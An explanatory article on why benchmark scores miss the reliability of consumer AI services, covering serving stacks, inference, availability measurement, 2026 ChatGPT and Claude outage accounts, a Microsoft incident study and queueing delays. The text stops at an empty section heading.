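# Reliability and consistency in large consumer AI services, and why benchmark scores do not measure them

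## What runs when a user sends a message, and what a benchmark measures

OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are consumer AI services, applications that let the public use a large language model by typing or speaking to it. Each has a free version and paid subscriptions. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It makes these predictions using its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer sets during training.

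A reliable AI service works when people turn to it and keeps working the way they have learned to expect. The numbers that companies publish with a new model are mostly benchmark scores, which measure something else. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and researchers use to compare models. A good score is evidence that a model can do those tasks. But subscribers reach the model through a serving stack, which includes the app, the router, the prompts, the inference software and the chips, and a fault anywhere in it can spoil an answer that the model was able to give.

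### How many people use these services

The official counts are a little hard to compare. In late February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, more than 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users. By the end of September, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company announced more than 100 million paying subscribers at a press briefing in early December.

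Paid ChatGPT plans grew by roughly 70% in the nine months after February, not quite doubling. February's 50 million covered only consumer subscriptions, while December's 100 million also includes business ones. Adding February's 9 million business users gives a fairer starting point of about 59 million. OpenAI has not published the split, so nobody outside the company knows how many of the 100 million are private individuals. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans* (Kowalski, 2026) counts plans rather than people, which is the safer reading because someone may have one plan at work and another at home.

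The Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in the third quarter of 2026, up from 650 million a year before (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Google counts users by the month, which produces a bigger number than counting by the week would. Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not disclose how many people pay for Gemini or use it daily. No rival to ChatGPT has disclosed a paying audience as large as ChatGPT's.

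At this size, small fractions stop being small. A fault that reaches one paying ChatGPT subscriber in a thousand reaches about 100,000 of them.

### From the app to the model

Suppose a subscriber pastes the conditions of a train ticket into the app and asks whether she can still get a refund.

The app sends the user's message to the company's servers, along with an identifier for the conversation and proof that she has logged in. Software there checks the login and looks up her plan. Banks and online shops do the same, with the same kinds of databases and network equipment. If a database or a piece of network equipment breaks, she gets an error page no matter how good the model is.

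Next, the rate limiter caps how much each account can use in a given period. In one common design, each account has an allowance that shrinks with each request and refills at a steady rate. When it runs out, the service either refuses further requests or sends them to a smaller model until the allowance recovers. More expensive plans come with larger allowances.

The router then makes two choices. One is which model will answer. Some services let the user choose, and others choose automatically based on how hard the question looks, but the user's plan limits which models are available. From October 9, 2026, free Gemini accounts kept access only to the lightest model, Flash-Lite, according to Rijo. Google later released the stronger Gemini 4 Argon to consumers only on its paid Pro and Ultra plans. Two people using Gemini may therefore get answers from quite different models.

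The router also chooses where to send the request. The company runs many copies of the same model on many groups of servers, often in several data centers, and the router looks for a copy with spare capacity.

Before the model can start, software must assemble its full input. A language model keeps nothing from one message to the next, so the service must supply the whole conversation again every time. The input begins with the system prompt, the company's instructions to the model, which might cover tone, today's date, the tools on offer and the subjects to decline. The software then adds any notes the service has saved about this user, the earlier messages, the ticket conditions and her question. She typed perhaps a dozen words, but the model may well receive several thousand. The total length is limited to what is called the context window, and when a conversation outgrows it, the software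 cuts or summarizes the older parts.

### Inference

Inference means running a trained model to produce an answer, one token at a time. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes. It is often part of a word, so "refundable" might become "refund" plus "able", and in English it averages around three-quarters of a word. Companies measure their traffic in tokens. According to Rijo, Google's APIs, which let other companies' software send requests to its models, were handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by late October 2026, or more than half a billion a second. OpenAI said its own APIs handled more than 15 billion a minute when ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, before it reached 1.2 billion.

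The model responds to a message in two stages. It first processes the entire input at once, then writes the answer one token at a time, with each new token depending on everything before it. At each of the model's many layers, every token gets two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To produce the next token, the model computes a third list, the query, from the latest token at each layer, compares it with the keys of all the earlier tokens, and blends their values according to how well the keys match the query. The earlier keys and values do not change, so the inference software stores them in the key-value (KV) cache instead of recomputing them for every new token.

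The cache greatly reduces the number of tokens the model has to process. Suppose the ticket conditions and the rest of the input come to 3,000 tokens and the answer to 500. Without a cache, the model would process 3,000 tokens to write the first token of the answer, 3,001 to write the second and so on, about 1.6 million in total. With a cache, it processes the 3,000 once and then one more for each further token, 3,499 in total. The cache grows with the conversation and takes up the chip's fastest and scarcest storage, which limits how many conversations one machine can handle at once. It is also a reason to route a follow-up question to the same machine, where the cache from the previous message may still be stored.

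Her request shares a chip with other users' requests. An AI chip can calculate much faster than it can fetch weights from memory, so it would be idle most of the time if it fetched them for one person's token at a time. The inference software therefore groups requests into a batch, which the chip processes together, so that each fetch serves all of them. In most modern systems, new requests join the batch and finished ones leave it at every step, so the requests processed alongside hers can change from one token to the next. A bigger batch produces more tokens overall but makes each user wait a little longer for theirs. Companies have strong reasons to keep their chips full. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026), Google's chief executive, described the company as still "supply constrained" in July, with more demand for its models than its machines could meet.

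The biggest models do not fit on one chip, so the software spreads them over several, which exchange results at every step. The chips also vary. OpenAI's February announcement mentions two generations of NVIDIA hardware, Hopper and Blackwell, in operation at Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, with a third, Vera Rubin, on the way. The router's choice of server may therefore also determine the type of chip and which company's data center handles the message.

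### Choosing the words

Each pass through the model ends in a score for every token in its vocabulary, often 100,000 of them or more. Something has to turn those scores into one token. The usual method is sampling: the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random according to them. Temperature is the setting for how much chance enters the choice. If *z* is a token's score and *T* the temperature, then

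p(token) = exp(z / T) ÷ the sum of exp(z / T) over all tokens

Suppose only three tokens could plausibly open the answer to the refund question: "Yes" with a score of 2, "No" with a score of 1 and "Only" with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises "Yes" to 87% and reduces "No" to 12%. At a temperature of 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and always picks the most likely token. When a question has a clear answer, real scores are usually far more lopsided than in this example. Consumer apps generally offer no temperature control, so the company decides how much randomness goes into a subscriber's answers.

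The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model outputs a marker that ends the answer. A short reply takes several hundred runs.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the user sees only a summary of it or nothing at all. The effort setting controls how long a model reasons. On the ticket question, it might use a few hundred tokens at low effort and many thousands at high effort, and each token takes time and costs the company money. The weights are the same at both settings, but the answers can differ considerably in quality. Some plans let the subscriber choose the level. Otherwise she gets the company's default, which the company can change at any time without changing the model.

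Sometimes the model's output is a request for a tool, such as a web search for the railway's current refund rules. The software runs the search, adds the results to the input and starts inference again. Agents, which carry out a task over many steps, do this repeatedly. Faisal describes OpenAI's agent Dots as following up on business matters and watching household expenses in one continuing thread, and it can keep working when the user is away. One instruction to such an agent may start a long series of requests, and the service has to work for each of them.

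Safety filters, typically smaller models that classify text as acceptable or unacceptable, check both the user's message and the model's reply. They can stop a reply halfway or replace it with a refusal, and when a filter does this by mistake, it looks to the user like a bad model. The servers stream the reply to the app in small pieces, and the app formats it into paragraphs, tables and links and saves it to the user's history. If the connection drops during this step, the user loses the answer even if it was correct.

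### How a benchmark score comes about

A benchmark reaches the same weights through fewer steps. The tester, either the developer or an outside group, starts with a fixed set of tasks, say 500 of them, such as mathematics problems with known answers or software bugs with automatic checks that show whether a repair works. The tester picks a model version, usually a snapshot (a dated, fixed version that a developer can keep using), and reaches it through the API. This bypasses the app and the consumer login, and normally the consumer router and system prompt too. The tester also chooses the settings, including temperature, effort and maximum answer length. Testers often choose high effort because it tends to score better.

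A script then sends the tasks one after another, or many at a time. If a request fails because the server is overloaded, the script waits, tries again, and passes only the completed attempt to the grader. Unless the benchmark sets a time limit, an answer that took ten minutes gets the same score as one that took ten seconds. This makes sense if the aim is to find out what the model can do, because a dropped connection doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task.

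Grading comes next. A program compares each answer with the right one, or runs the automatic checks, or, for open-ended tasks, has another model judge the result. Each task typically earns a 1 or a 0, and the score is the average:

score = number of tasks solved ÷ number of tasks

A model that solves 400 of the 500 tasks scores 80%, but that score depends partly on chance. If we treat the tasks as a random sample of similar ones, the standard error is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500, or about 1.8 percentage points, so a rival that scores 81% is not clearly better. Careful testers also run every task several times and average the results. This makes the score more stable but hides how much the answers varied between runs, which is one of several reasons why a high score is poor evidence of reliability.

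A headline score may come from a model that subscribers cannot use. Rijo reports that Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on one AI index when Google announced it on October 28, 2026, but that Google at first restricted it to a group of trusted cybersecurity defenders. People paying for Gemini that week were therefore using a different model.

### What a paying user relies on

OpenAI's February announcement promised that, as usage grows, people would notice "faster responses, higher reliability, stronger safety, and more consistent performance". It attached no measurement to any of them. Leaving safety aside, a paying user relies on five properties of the service, and each needs its own kind of measurement:

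- Availability is the share of time, or of valid requests, for which the service works.
- Speed is how soon an answer begins and how quickly the rest of it follows.
- Repeatability is the degree to which the same request, sent again, gets the same answer.
- Equivalence across servers is the degree to which a model behaves alike on whichever machines handle the request.
- Stability across updates is the degree to which things that worked before a change to the model or the serving stack still work after it.

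## Availability: how often the service answers at all

A service that gives no answer has no speed or consistency to measure, so availability comes before everything else a subscriber relies on. It is harder to measure than it sounds. In late November 2026, OpenAI reported 99.95% availability for ChatGPT conversations, while an outside monitor reported 73% for ChatGPT. Both figures can be right because they count different things.

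### Minutes and requests

The older definition of availability uses the clock:

availability = time the service works ÷ total time

A service with 99.9% availability can be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. Each additional nine in the percentage cuts that allowance to a tenth.

| Availability | Failure allowed in 30 days | Failure allowed in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7 h 12 min | 21 h 36 min |
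| 99.5% | 3 h 36 min | 10 h 48 min |
| 99.9% | 43 min | 2 h 10 min |
| 99.95% | 22 min | 65 min |
| 99.99% | 4 min | 13 min |

This suits something that is either on or off, such as a single web server. A service the size of ChatGPT is hardly ever fully off. One model fails while the others work, or people in one region can't log in, or every tenth message gets an error. Somebody then has to decide whether such a minute counts as working. Counting requests avoids the decision:

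availability = valid requests that succeed ÷ all valid requests

Microsoft's engineers count only valid requests when they calculate availability, according to *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025). They exclude requests that fail through the sender's fault, such as badly formed ones.

A short ChatGPT outage on February 12, 2026 illustrates how much the two definitions can differ. OpenAI (2026) explained that a routine software deployment deleted a setting that some clusters of servers needed for routing, and those clusters rejected requests until new copies of the software started up. The outage lasted from 1:20 to 1:40 p.m. Pacific time, and successful conversation requests fell by about 35% in the worst five minutes. Measured by time, it used up nearly half of a month's allowance at 99.9% availability. The loss was much smaller when measured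 by requests, equal to only seven minutes of total failure even if 35% of requests had failed for the whole 20 minutes.

Counting requests can misrepresent how many people an outage affects. When a request fails, the app often sends it again, so one user can add several failures to the count, while someone who gives up or can't log in adds none. On July 21, 2026, a supplier's unintended maintenance and two database restarts stopped new logins to ChatGPT for about 22 minutes and then for another 10. People who had already signed in could continue, and the models kept running, according to OpenAI (2026). A company that measured only conversation requests could have recorded nearly perfect availability that afternoon.

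Measured availability also depends on where the company counts failures. Ranganathan and colleagues describe long requests that timed out at the front of Microsoft's system while the servers behind it finished the work and recorded a success. For one customer, these timeouts made up 2.72% of requests in February 2025. They fell to 0.47% in March, after engineers changed the system to keep connections alive during long requests, for instance by sending the answer in pieces. A similar failure can happen in the user's browser. In September 2025, badly set rules for blocking denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site with junk traffic, stopped part of the ChatGPT web page's code from loading. OpenAI estimated that up to 20% of page loads failed to display answers during the affected period, though many of those answers may well have existed on its servers.

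Small failure rates matter more for agents, because one job can take many requests. If a job needs 100 requests and each succeeds 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 100 succeed is 0.999^100, or about 90%, so about one job in ten would hit at least one error. In practice, failures cluster, so most jobs would see none and a few would see many. A well-built agent also retries failed requests. But an error that a person chatting would fix by pressing a button can stop an agent running unattended.

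### Targets and error budgets

A service level objective (SLO) is a company's internal target for a measure such as availability. If the target is 99.9% of requests in a month, the company tolerates failures in the remaining 0.1%, called the error budget. A service that receives a billion valid requests in a month can fail a million of them and still meet the target. If traffic were even, a complete one-hour outage would use 139% of the month's error budget.

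The budget helps settle an old argument between engineers who want to release changes and engineers who want nothing to break. The team can release changes while some of the budget remains. Once failures have used it up, the team holds back risky releases and works on repairs. A stricter target therefore reduces failures but also limits changes, and a company that tolerated no failure at all could never change anything.

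A service level agreement (SLA) is a contractual promise about the same kind of measure, with a remedy if the company misses it. Companies usually set the SLA looser than the SLO, so that if service worsens, they miss their own target first and have a chance to fix the problem before they owe anyone money.

### What the status pages report

OpenAI (2026) put ChatGPT's uptime at 99.91% for December 2025 to March 2026, which allows just under two hours of downtime over 90 days. Yet a login failure on February 3 took nearly three hours to resolve fully, and the outage on February 12 took another 20 minutes. OpenAI evidently does not count every minute of a partial failure as downtime. It notes that its figures combine all subscription tiers, models and types of error, and that an individual customer's availability may differ.

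By late November 2026 the status page had a lower figure for ChatGPT as a whole, 99.26%, which would be 16 hours of downtime over 90 days. OpenAI also listed figures for 16 separate parts, including 99.95% for conversations, 99.93% for login, and 99.55% for the Agent feature, which was the worst. The overall figure is lower than that of any part, so it can't be an average. The downtime of the 16 parts adds up to about 0.80% of the period, slightly more than the overall downtime of 0.74%. That is about what one would expect if OpenAI counts ChatGPT as down whenever any part is down, and the outages overlapped little.

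If so, the fall from 99.91% to 99.26% is weak evidence that ChatGPT got worse during 2026. The group had 12 parts in the winter, and each new part can also fail. For someone who only chats, the figure for conversations is more useful, and it corresponds to about 65 minutes of failure in 90 days.

The 73% figure comes from *ChatGPT vs. Claude*, a comparison by Pulsetic, a company that sells website monitoring. It covers the 90 days to about November 24, 2026, which probably overlaps with most of the period behind OpenAI's November figures. Pulsetic defines uptime as the share of time with no incident open on the provider's official status page. By that definition, ChatGPT's uptime was 73.41%, which means OpenAI had an incident open for about 24 of the 90 days. One incident, which lasted 23 and a half hours, concerned delayed data about API costs. It probably didn't affect anyone chatting,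 but Pulsetic counted it the same as a total outage.

Pingoru (2026), another monitoring company, also counts hours with an open incident. For ChatGPT, that share ranged from 6% of hours in September to 25% in July. Both companies' figures depend on what OpenAI posts and how promptly it closes incidents, so a provider that reports every small fault will look worse than one that doesn't. The availability an ordinary subscriber gets is probably much closer to OpenAI's figure than to Pulsetic's, though it may be far below 99.95% for someone whose plan or model is affected by an outage.

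Trackers measure the length of the same outage differently. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI posted a notice of errors in ChatGPT conversations at 20:45 UTC. APIStatus.watch's *OpenAI outage on Nov 30, 2026* (2026) lists a partial outage of 25 minutes, ending when OpenAI said error rates had fallen. IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 30 November 2026* (2026) lists 52 minutes, because that site counts an outage until everything looks normal. Pulsetic's definition would count the outage until OpenAI closed the incident, which was still open when APIStatus.watch wrote its account.

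Anthropic's figures for Claude are lower than OpenAI's figure for conversations. Anthropic (2026) reported 98.82% for claude.ai, its consumer site, for the 90 days to June 10, 2026, which amounts to about 25 hours of downtime. For the 90 days to August 26, Anthropic (2026) reported 99.36%, or nearly 14 hours. A single percentage for a service with several models can hide large differences between them. During an outage that began at 15:08 UTC on June 5, Claude Opus 4.6 recovered after 17 minutes, while Opus 4.5 took two hours and 21 minutes.

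The ranking of the companies reverses depending on whether they are compared by uptime or by major incidents. Pulsetic ranks Claude first on 90-day uptime, with 79.85%, but over the same 90 days it counted 29 major incidents for Claude and 13 for ChatGPT, whose incidents were mostly minor.

### How outages spread through parts that are not the model

Answering a message requires many systems to work at once. If it requires five, each available 99.9% of the time and failing independently, all five work at once about 99.5% of the time (0.999^5). That means more than three and a half hours of failure in 30 days, compared with 43 minutes for each system alone. In practice, the failures are often not independent, because the systems share databases, networks and settings, and one fault can bring down several together.

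The outage of June 2, 2026 is a good example because OpenAI (2026) describes it step by step.

At about 9:46 p.m. Pacific time, OpenAI's systems were receiving a change to their configuration, the settings that control how software behaves. The change made an internal service repeatedly open connections to a backend system that other services also used. These connections used up capacity in the shared infrastructure, and communication with several of those services began to fail. The failures then affected customers in three ways.

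Software that used OpenAI's Responses API had to wait for a backend system before the model could start. Those requests became slow, and some failed.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, depended on a separate system that supports usage limits. When that system malfunctioned, the software treated requests as over the limit and refused them with error 429, the standard code for "too many requests". Users well within their allowance got the same error as users who had used it up.

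In ChatGPT, the shared fault affected the account and login services. Some users could not sign in, and others could not hold a conversation.

Engineers switched off the new configuration and moved traffic away from the damaged infrastructure. They also added a temporary fix to stop Codex from refusing legitimate requests. Codex recovered by about 10:35 p.m. and the other affected services by 12:01 a.m., two and a quarter hours after the incident began.

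When a rate limiter can't check an account's usage, it can let every request through, which risks overloading the machines, or refuse every request, which turns a fault in usage tracking into an outage. Codex's limiter refused the requests. This can also distort availability statistics, because a company that treats over-limit refusals as the customer's fault, and so excludes them from its valid requests, would not count these errors as failures.

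Several outages later that summer happened in a similar way. On July 14, a change to routing settings overloaded a small part of the available capacity by sending it far more web traffic than intended. OpenAI (2026) reported that some people could not load ChatGPT or sign in for about 40 minutes, until engineers reversed the change.

The outage on July 23 lasted much longer, from 7:44 a.m. to 2:26 p.m. Pacific time. It began when an infrastructure provider's maintenance system ran a routine job on more network devices than planned and removed routes that traffic needed. OpenAI's engineers started moving traffic out of the affected region about an hour later, and the provider undid the change. Then the provider's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks switched on in other regions and dropped traffic there, causing a second wave of errors. OpenAI (2026) has since promised to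 spread critical services across more regions and to work with the provider on more precise protection.

Two days later, a configuration update was incompatible with the running version of an internal service. The service could no longer fetch essential user data, so logins and much else failed. Engineers rolled the update back after about 50 minutes, but a bug in the deployment system kept them from properly blocking the bad version, and an automated process installed it again at 4:24 a.m. The second disruption lasted 34 minutes, according to OpenAI (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) describes this as the company's fourth incident in four days.

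On August 19, a deployment left two incompatible configurations on the systems that check logins. These systems also verify requests from people who have already signed in, so some of those users also could not start or continue a conversation. OpenAI (2026) reported that the incident lasted about 29 minutes.

The login failure of February 3 began with a configuration change that had passed its tests in staging, a rehearsal copy of the live system, but behaved differently in production. As logins failed, people's apps kept retrying. The extra traffic loaded the systems behind the login page and slowed the delivery of the configuration that servers needed to recover. Most regions recovered in 51 minutes, but one took until 3:05 p.m., nearly three hours after the failure began (OpenAI, 2026).

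These faults left the models themselves untouched, but the outage of March 4 took several inference engines, the programs that run the models, out of service together. OpenAI has automated systems that assign machines to models, and a circuit breaker, which stops an operation when something looks wrong, had paused some of their work. During the pause, the software kept queuing changes based on outdated information about which machines were doing what. When the breaker released, all the changes ran at once and caused the outage. OpenAI (2026) reported that API requests to several models slowed or failed for about half an hour, and that GPT-4o mini was the worst affected of the major models.

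Including the February 12 deployment and the July 21 database restarts, OpenAI publicly explained nine incidents between February and August 2026. Six began with the company's own configuration changes or deployments and two with a supplier's maintenance. Only the March outage took away the capacity to run models. The sample is small and OpenAI chose which incidents to explain, so the proportions may not hold for smaller faults. But they fit with how large services work, since a new setting can reach every server within minutes, while a broken chip affects only the requests that use it.

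Most of the remedies OpenAI lists slow changes down. They include canary releases, which apply a change to a small share of traffic first, and limits on how much traffic engineers can move at once. These measures don't protect against suppliers' mistakes. One morning in November 2025, a faulty configuration at a networking supplier blocked ChatGPT's website for some users for about three hours, while the iPhone and Android apps and the API kept working, according to OpenAI (2025).

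### The outages of autumn 2026

On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT and Codex returned elevated errors from 2:58 to 4:55 p.m. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) classes the incident as minor. Chowdhury (2026), in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT down, millions locked out from the AI chatbot*, called it one of the most severe digital failures of the decade and cited more than 30,000 reports within an hour on Downdetector, a site where users report faults. That is a lot of reports for Downdetector but very few compared with ChatGPT's weekly audience. Since only a few of the people who hit an error report it, we can't work out what share of requests failed from the number of reports.

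Claude and xAI's chatbot Grok had trouble the same day. Chowdhury suggests that people locked out of ChatGPT moved to them and overloaded them. That fits poorly with the order of events in Android Authority's *Is ChatGPT down for you?* (2026), which describes ChatGPT as joining Claude and Grok in having problems. Overflow between services is plausible, but neither account gives evidence for it here. OpenAI resolved the incident and warned that some people who control Codex remotely might have to pair their phones again.

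Several smaller disruptions occurred in November and early December. OpenAI's *Elevated Errors On API* (2026) lists 14 components of its developer service, including login, as affected on November 9. On November 25, ChatGPT conversations failed at an elevated rate for four hours and 24 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026). OpenAI's *Elevated errors in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the November 30 outage also affected voice conversations, some of which were not saved to the user's history.

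On December 1, 2026, ChatGPT chats and the agent Dots had problems for 55 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 1 December 2026* (2026). Schenck (2026) reported in *OpenAI confirms ChatGPT service disruption* that the company had put a fix in place within about 45 minutes. On December 5, OpenAI opened another investigation, according to its *Elevated errors in ChatGPT conversations* (2026). In the notices it posted during these incidents, OpenAI described symptoms but named no causes.

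The effect of the disruptions on OpenAI's published uptime depends on how the company labels them. OpenAI classed the errors of November 25 as "degraded performance", as it did those of December 1 in *Degarded performance with Dots and Chat* (2026). It classed the errors of November 30 as a "partial outage". Status-page software commonly counts only a fraction of a partial outage's length as downtime and does not count degraded performance. If OpenAI follows that convention, the four hours of errors on November 25 would not lower its uptime figure, and the shorter outage on November 30 would count as a few minutes of downtime.

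Claude's incidents in the same weeks affected some users much more than others. For 66 hours in mid-November, signing in with an Apple account failed in the Claude app for iPhones, mainly for new users. On November 12 and 13, a fault at Microsoft broke Claude's connection to customers' mail and calendars for more than 24 hours, and Anthropic (2026) could do little except wait for Microsoft to repair it. Most Claude users noticed neither fault, but the service was close to useless for a new customer with only an Apple login, or for a business that had built its office routine around the mail connection.

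### Microsoft's study of 156 incidents

Companies publish accounts of outages that many people noticed, but Ranganathan and colleagues had access to a much fuller record, the internal incident files of a Microsoft platform that runs AI models for customers. They studied all 156 incidents from April to June 2025 that the company had rated severity 2 or 2.5, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 4 (mildest). A 2.5 is as harmful as a 2, but engineers resolved it during business hours.

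To sort the incidents by cause, two engineers independently labeled about a fifth of them using a draft rulebook, compared their answers and tightened the rules. Five engineers then labeled about 31 incidents each. As a check, the team drew 31 incidents at random, labeled them again and compared the results. The two sets of labels agreed about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck, was 0.89, where 1 means perfect agreement:

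kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two people guessing causes at the rates they occurred would agree on about 43% of the incidents. After correcting for chance, agreement on 29 of the 31 incidents gives a score of (0.935 − 0.427) ÷ (1 − 0.427), or about 0.89. The labels are consistent, but with only 31 incidents the uncertainty is wide, from 0.75 to 1.

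Inference engine failures were the largest group, with 94 incidents, or about 60%. Around 40% of those were timeouts, and 29% came from the engine running out of resources such as memory. Infrastructure problems, such as faulty machines and badly configured deployments, accounted for 20% of all incidents. Model configuration errors made up 16%, mostly missing or wrong headers, the labels sent with a request. The last 4% were operational failures, such as a misconfigured alert.

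Automatic monitoring caught 115 of the incidents, about 74%, before a customer reported them, and missed the other 41. In 44 cases, or 28%, engineers had to write a hotfix, an urgent change to code or configuration. They added capacity in 15 cases, restarted machines in 14 and redirected traffic in seven. In 75 cases, nearly half, they only watched until the problem went away, which still took up their time.

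In April, a quarter of Microsoft's incidents took more than about 32 hours from the start of the fault until engineers had it under control, and in May the figure rose to 49 hours. Ranganathan and colleagues attribute the rise to manual repairs, since engineers have to validate a hotfix before releasing it. OpenAI's big outages ended within hours. A likely reason for the difference is that 96% of Microsoft's incidents affected a single endpoint, meaning one address through which customers reach one deployed model, and a narrow fault is less urgent than one that locks out millions.

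How widely the faults spread also helps explain why Microsoft's engineers mostly blame the inference engine, while OpenAI's write-ups mostly describe other causes. Microsoft's platform serves models to other software, so it has no consumer login page or chat history to break. The study doesn't weight incidents by the number of people affected, so a timeout on one little-used model counts as much as a widespread failure. Its data also contain no incidents rated 0 or 1, the levels where one would expect a general outage. The two records suggest that engine faults are frequent but narrow, while faults in shared settings, logins and networks are rarer but affect everyone.

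The study's authors work for the company whose service they describe, and they could not publish the raw data. They counted only the first cause in each incident's summary, even if several contributed. The study covered three months in 2025, and three-quarters of the incidents involved models that do not reason before they answer. Reasoning models and agents keep a connection busy for much longer, so timeouts may well make up a larger share of incidents today, though the study can't confirm this.

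### What business customers and subscribers are promised

Business contracts for cloud services commonly include a service-level agreement (SLA) that promises around 99.9% availability each month. If the provider falls short, the customer can usually get a credit against the bill, which grows as availability falls. The customer generally has to claim the credit, and the contract typically excludes planned maintenance, trial versions of new products and faults in the customer's own systems. Because the contract also defines how availability is measured, a provider can meet a 99.9% target in a month when many of its customers remember an outage. The credit is usually far less than the cost of a lost day's work, but the agreement gives the customer a specific target to hold the provider to.

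Consumer terms for AI apps generally don't promise a specific level of availability. The company offers the service as is, without guaranteeing that it will run uninterrupted. Consumer law can give subscribers rights that the terms leave out. In the European Union, for instance, if a paid digital service falls short of the contract or of what a buyer can reasonably expect, the subscriber can ask for a repair and, failing that, a lower price or an end to the contract. An hour of errors is unlikely to be enough for either a lower price or an end to the contract.

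Refunds would be a weak incentive to prevent outages in any case. A two-hour outage lasts about 0.3% of a month, so a proportional refund on a $20 monthly subscription would be about 6 cents. Even if the outage affected 100 million subscribers, the refunds would total only about $6 million. Companies have more reason to worry about subscribers cancelling.

Paying sometimes buys better protection. Microsoft's engineers gave high-priority customers their own endpoints so that surges from other users could not crowd them out. In the February 3 outage, people on ChatGPT's Free and cheap Go plans suffered most at the peak. But on November 25, OpenAI's *ChatGPT is experiencing elevated conversation errors* (2026) listed the Plus, Pro, Business, Team and Education plans as the ones affected.

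## Speed and capacity when demand is high

If a reply that normally takes ten seconds takes three minutes, many users will give up before it arrives, but the company may still count the request as a success in its availability figures. Delays like this usually happen because more requests are coming in than the chips can handle. As the shortage gets worse, users start to see errors, refusals and tighter usage limits.

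### Why AI answers are hard to schedule

A web server sends most pages in a few milliseconds, uses about the same amount of computation for each, and keeps almost nothing in fast memory afterwards, so an operator can estimate fairly accurately how many pages one machine can serve.

Nobody knows how much work a language model request will take until the model has finished it. A question about a train ticket might get one sentence or a full page, and a reasoning model might write thousands of hidden tokens before answering. A scheduler can therefore give short requests priority only by estimating which ones will be short.

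Memory is just as hard to plan. The KV cache grows during an answer, so a machine can have plenty of room when it accepts a request and run short half a minute later.

Reading prompts (prefill) also slows the writing of answers (decode). Prefill speed depends on how fast the chip calculates, and decode speed depends on how fast it fetches weights and caches from memory. *DistServe* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that adding a single prompt to a batch of answers in progress slowed both the prompt and the answers, and that longer prompts slowed the answers more. One user's reply can therefore stutter when another user submits a long document.

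Coding agents make this conflict worse. At each step, an agent sends the model a growing history of code, commands and results, and often gets a short instruction back. *AgentPerfBench* (2026) found that the number of calculations per byte fetched from memory on a single NVIDIA H100 chip reached 2,409 for coding agents and 181 for chat. The chip's calculating speed limits how fast it can read the agents' prompts, while its memory limits how many answers it can write at once. A machine tuned for chat may therefore be poorly suited to agents.

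### How to measure delay

Time to first token is the delay between sending a request and seeing the answer begin. Time between tokens is the gap between one token and the next, and engineers usually report its average over an answer, the time per output token. Together they give the total delay:

total delay = time to first token + time per output token × number of further tokens

If the first token takes 0.8 seconds and each later one takes 0.02 seconds, a 500-token answer takes about 10.8 seconds.

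Zhong and colleagues argue that a chatbot mainly needs to start replying quickly, because faster writing stops helping once it outpaces the reader. They put reading speed at 250 words a minute, or one token every 0.18 seconds at three-quarters of a word per token. The service in the example writes nine times faster than that. The argument is weaker for reasoning models. If the same model writes 5,000 hidden tokens first, the user waits more than 100 seconds to see a word, even though the server produced its first token in under a second. The argument also doesn't apply to an agent, which can't take its next step until the reply is complete.

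A five-second freeze in the middle of that 500-token answer would add only 0.01 seconds to the average time per token, so engineers also track tail latency, the delay for the slowest few percent of requests. A 99th-percentile delay of 30 seconds means that one request in a hundred takes longer than 30 seconds. Someone who asks a few questions a day will seldom have to wait that long, but an agent that makes 100 requests has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of at least one such delay, if slow requests occur at random.

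Goodput counts only the requests that finish within their delay targets. A server that completes ten requests a second, four of them too late, has a throughput of ten and a goodput of six. Zhong and colleagues use a stricter version for planning: the highest request rate per chip at which a set share of requests, say 90%, meets the targets for both the first token and the later ones.

### Why delays grow so suddenly

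Queueing theory explains much of this. In the simplest model, a single server takes one request at a time in order of arrival. Requests come at random, and the time each takes also varies at random around an average. If ρ is the share of time the server is busy, then

mean wait before service = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × mean service time

When every request takes the same time, the wait is half as long. Zhong and colleagues use this case to model chips dedicated to reading prompts, assuming the prompts are all the same length.

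| Share of time busy | Mean wait, jobs of random length | Mean wait, jobs of equal length |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 × service time | 0.5 × |
| 70% | 2.3 × | 1.2 × |
| 90% | 9 × | 4.5 × |
| 95% | 19 × | 9.5 × |

If an average answer takes ten seconds, people wait 23 seconds for it to start when the service is at 70% of capacity, and more than three minutes at 95%. An increase in traffic of about a third therefore makes the wait eight times as long. Half of the wait comes from unpredictable variation in how long each answer takes.

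Waits are shorter in a real service because it has many servers and a request can go to whichever is free. With 100 servers sharing one queue, the same model gives a mean wait at 95% use of only about a tenth of the service time. This is a good reason to run one big pool of machines instead of many small ones. It also means the 19 is not a forecast for ChatGPT, though it may be closer for a little-used model that runs on only a few machines.

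Pooling machines does not help once requests arrive faster than the machines can finish them. If traffic runs 10% above capacity for an hour, it leaves a backlog equal to six minutes of work for the entire service. If traffic then drops to 10% below capacity, clearing the backlog takes another hour. Users and apps that resend requests make the overload worse, as happened in ChatGPT's login failure of February 3.

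### Continuous batching

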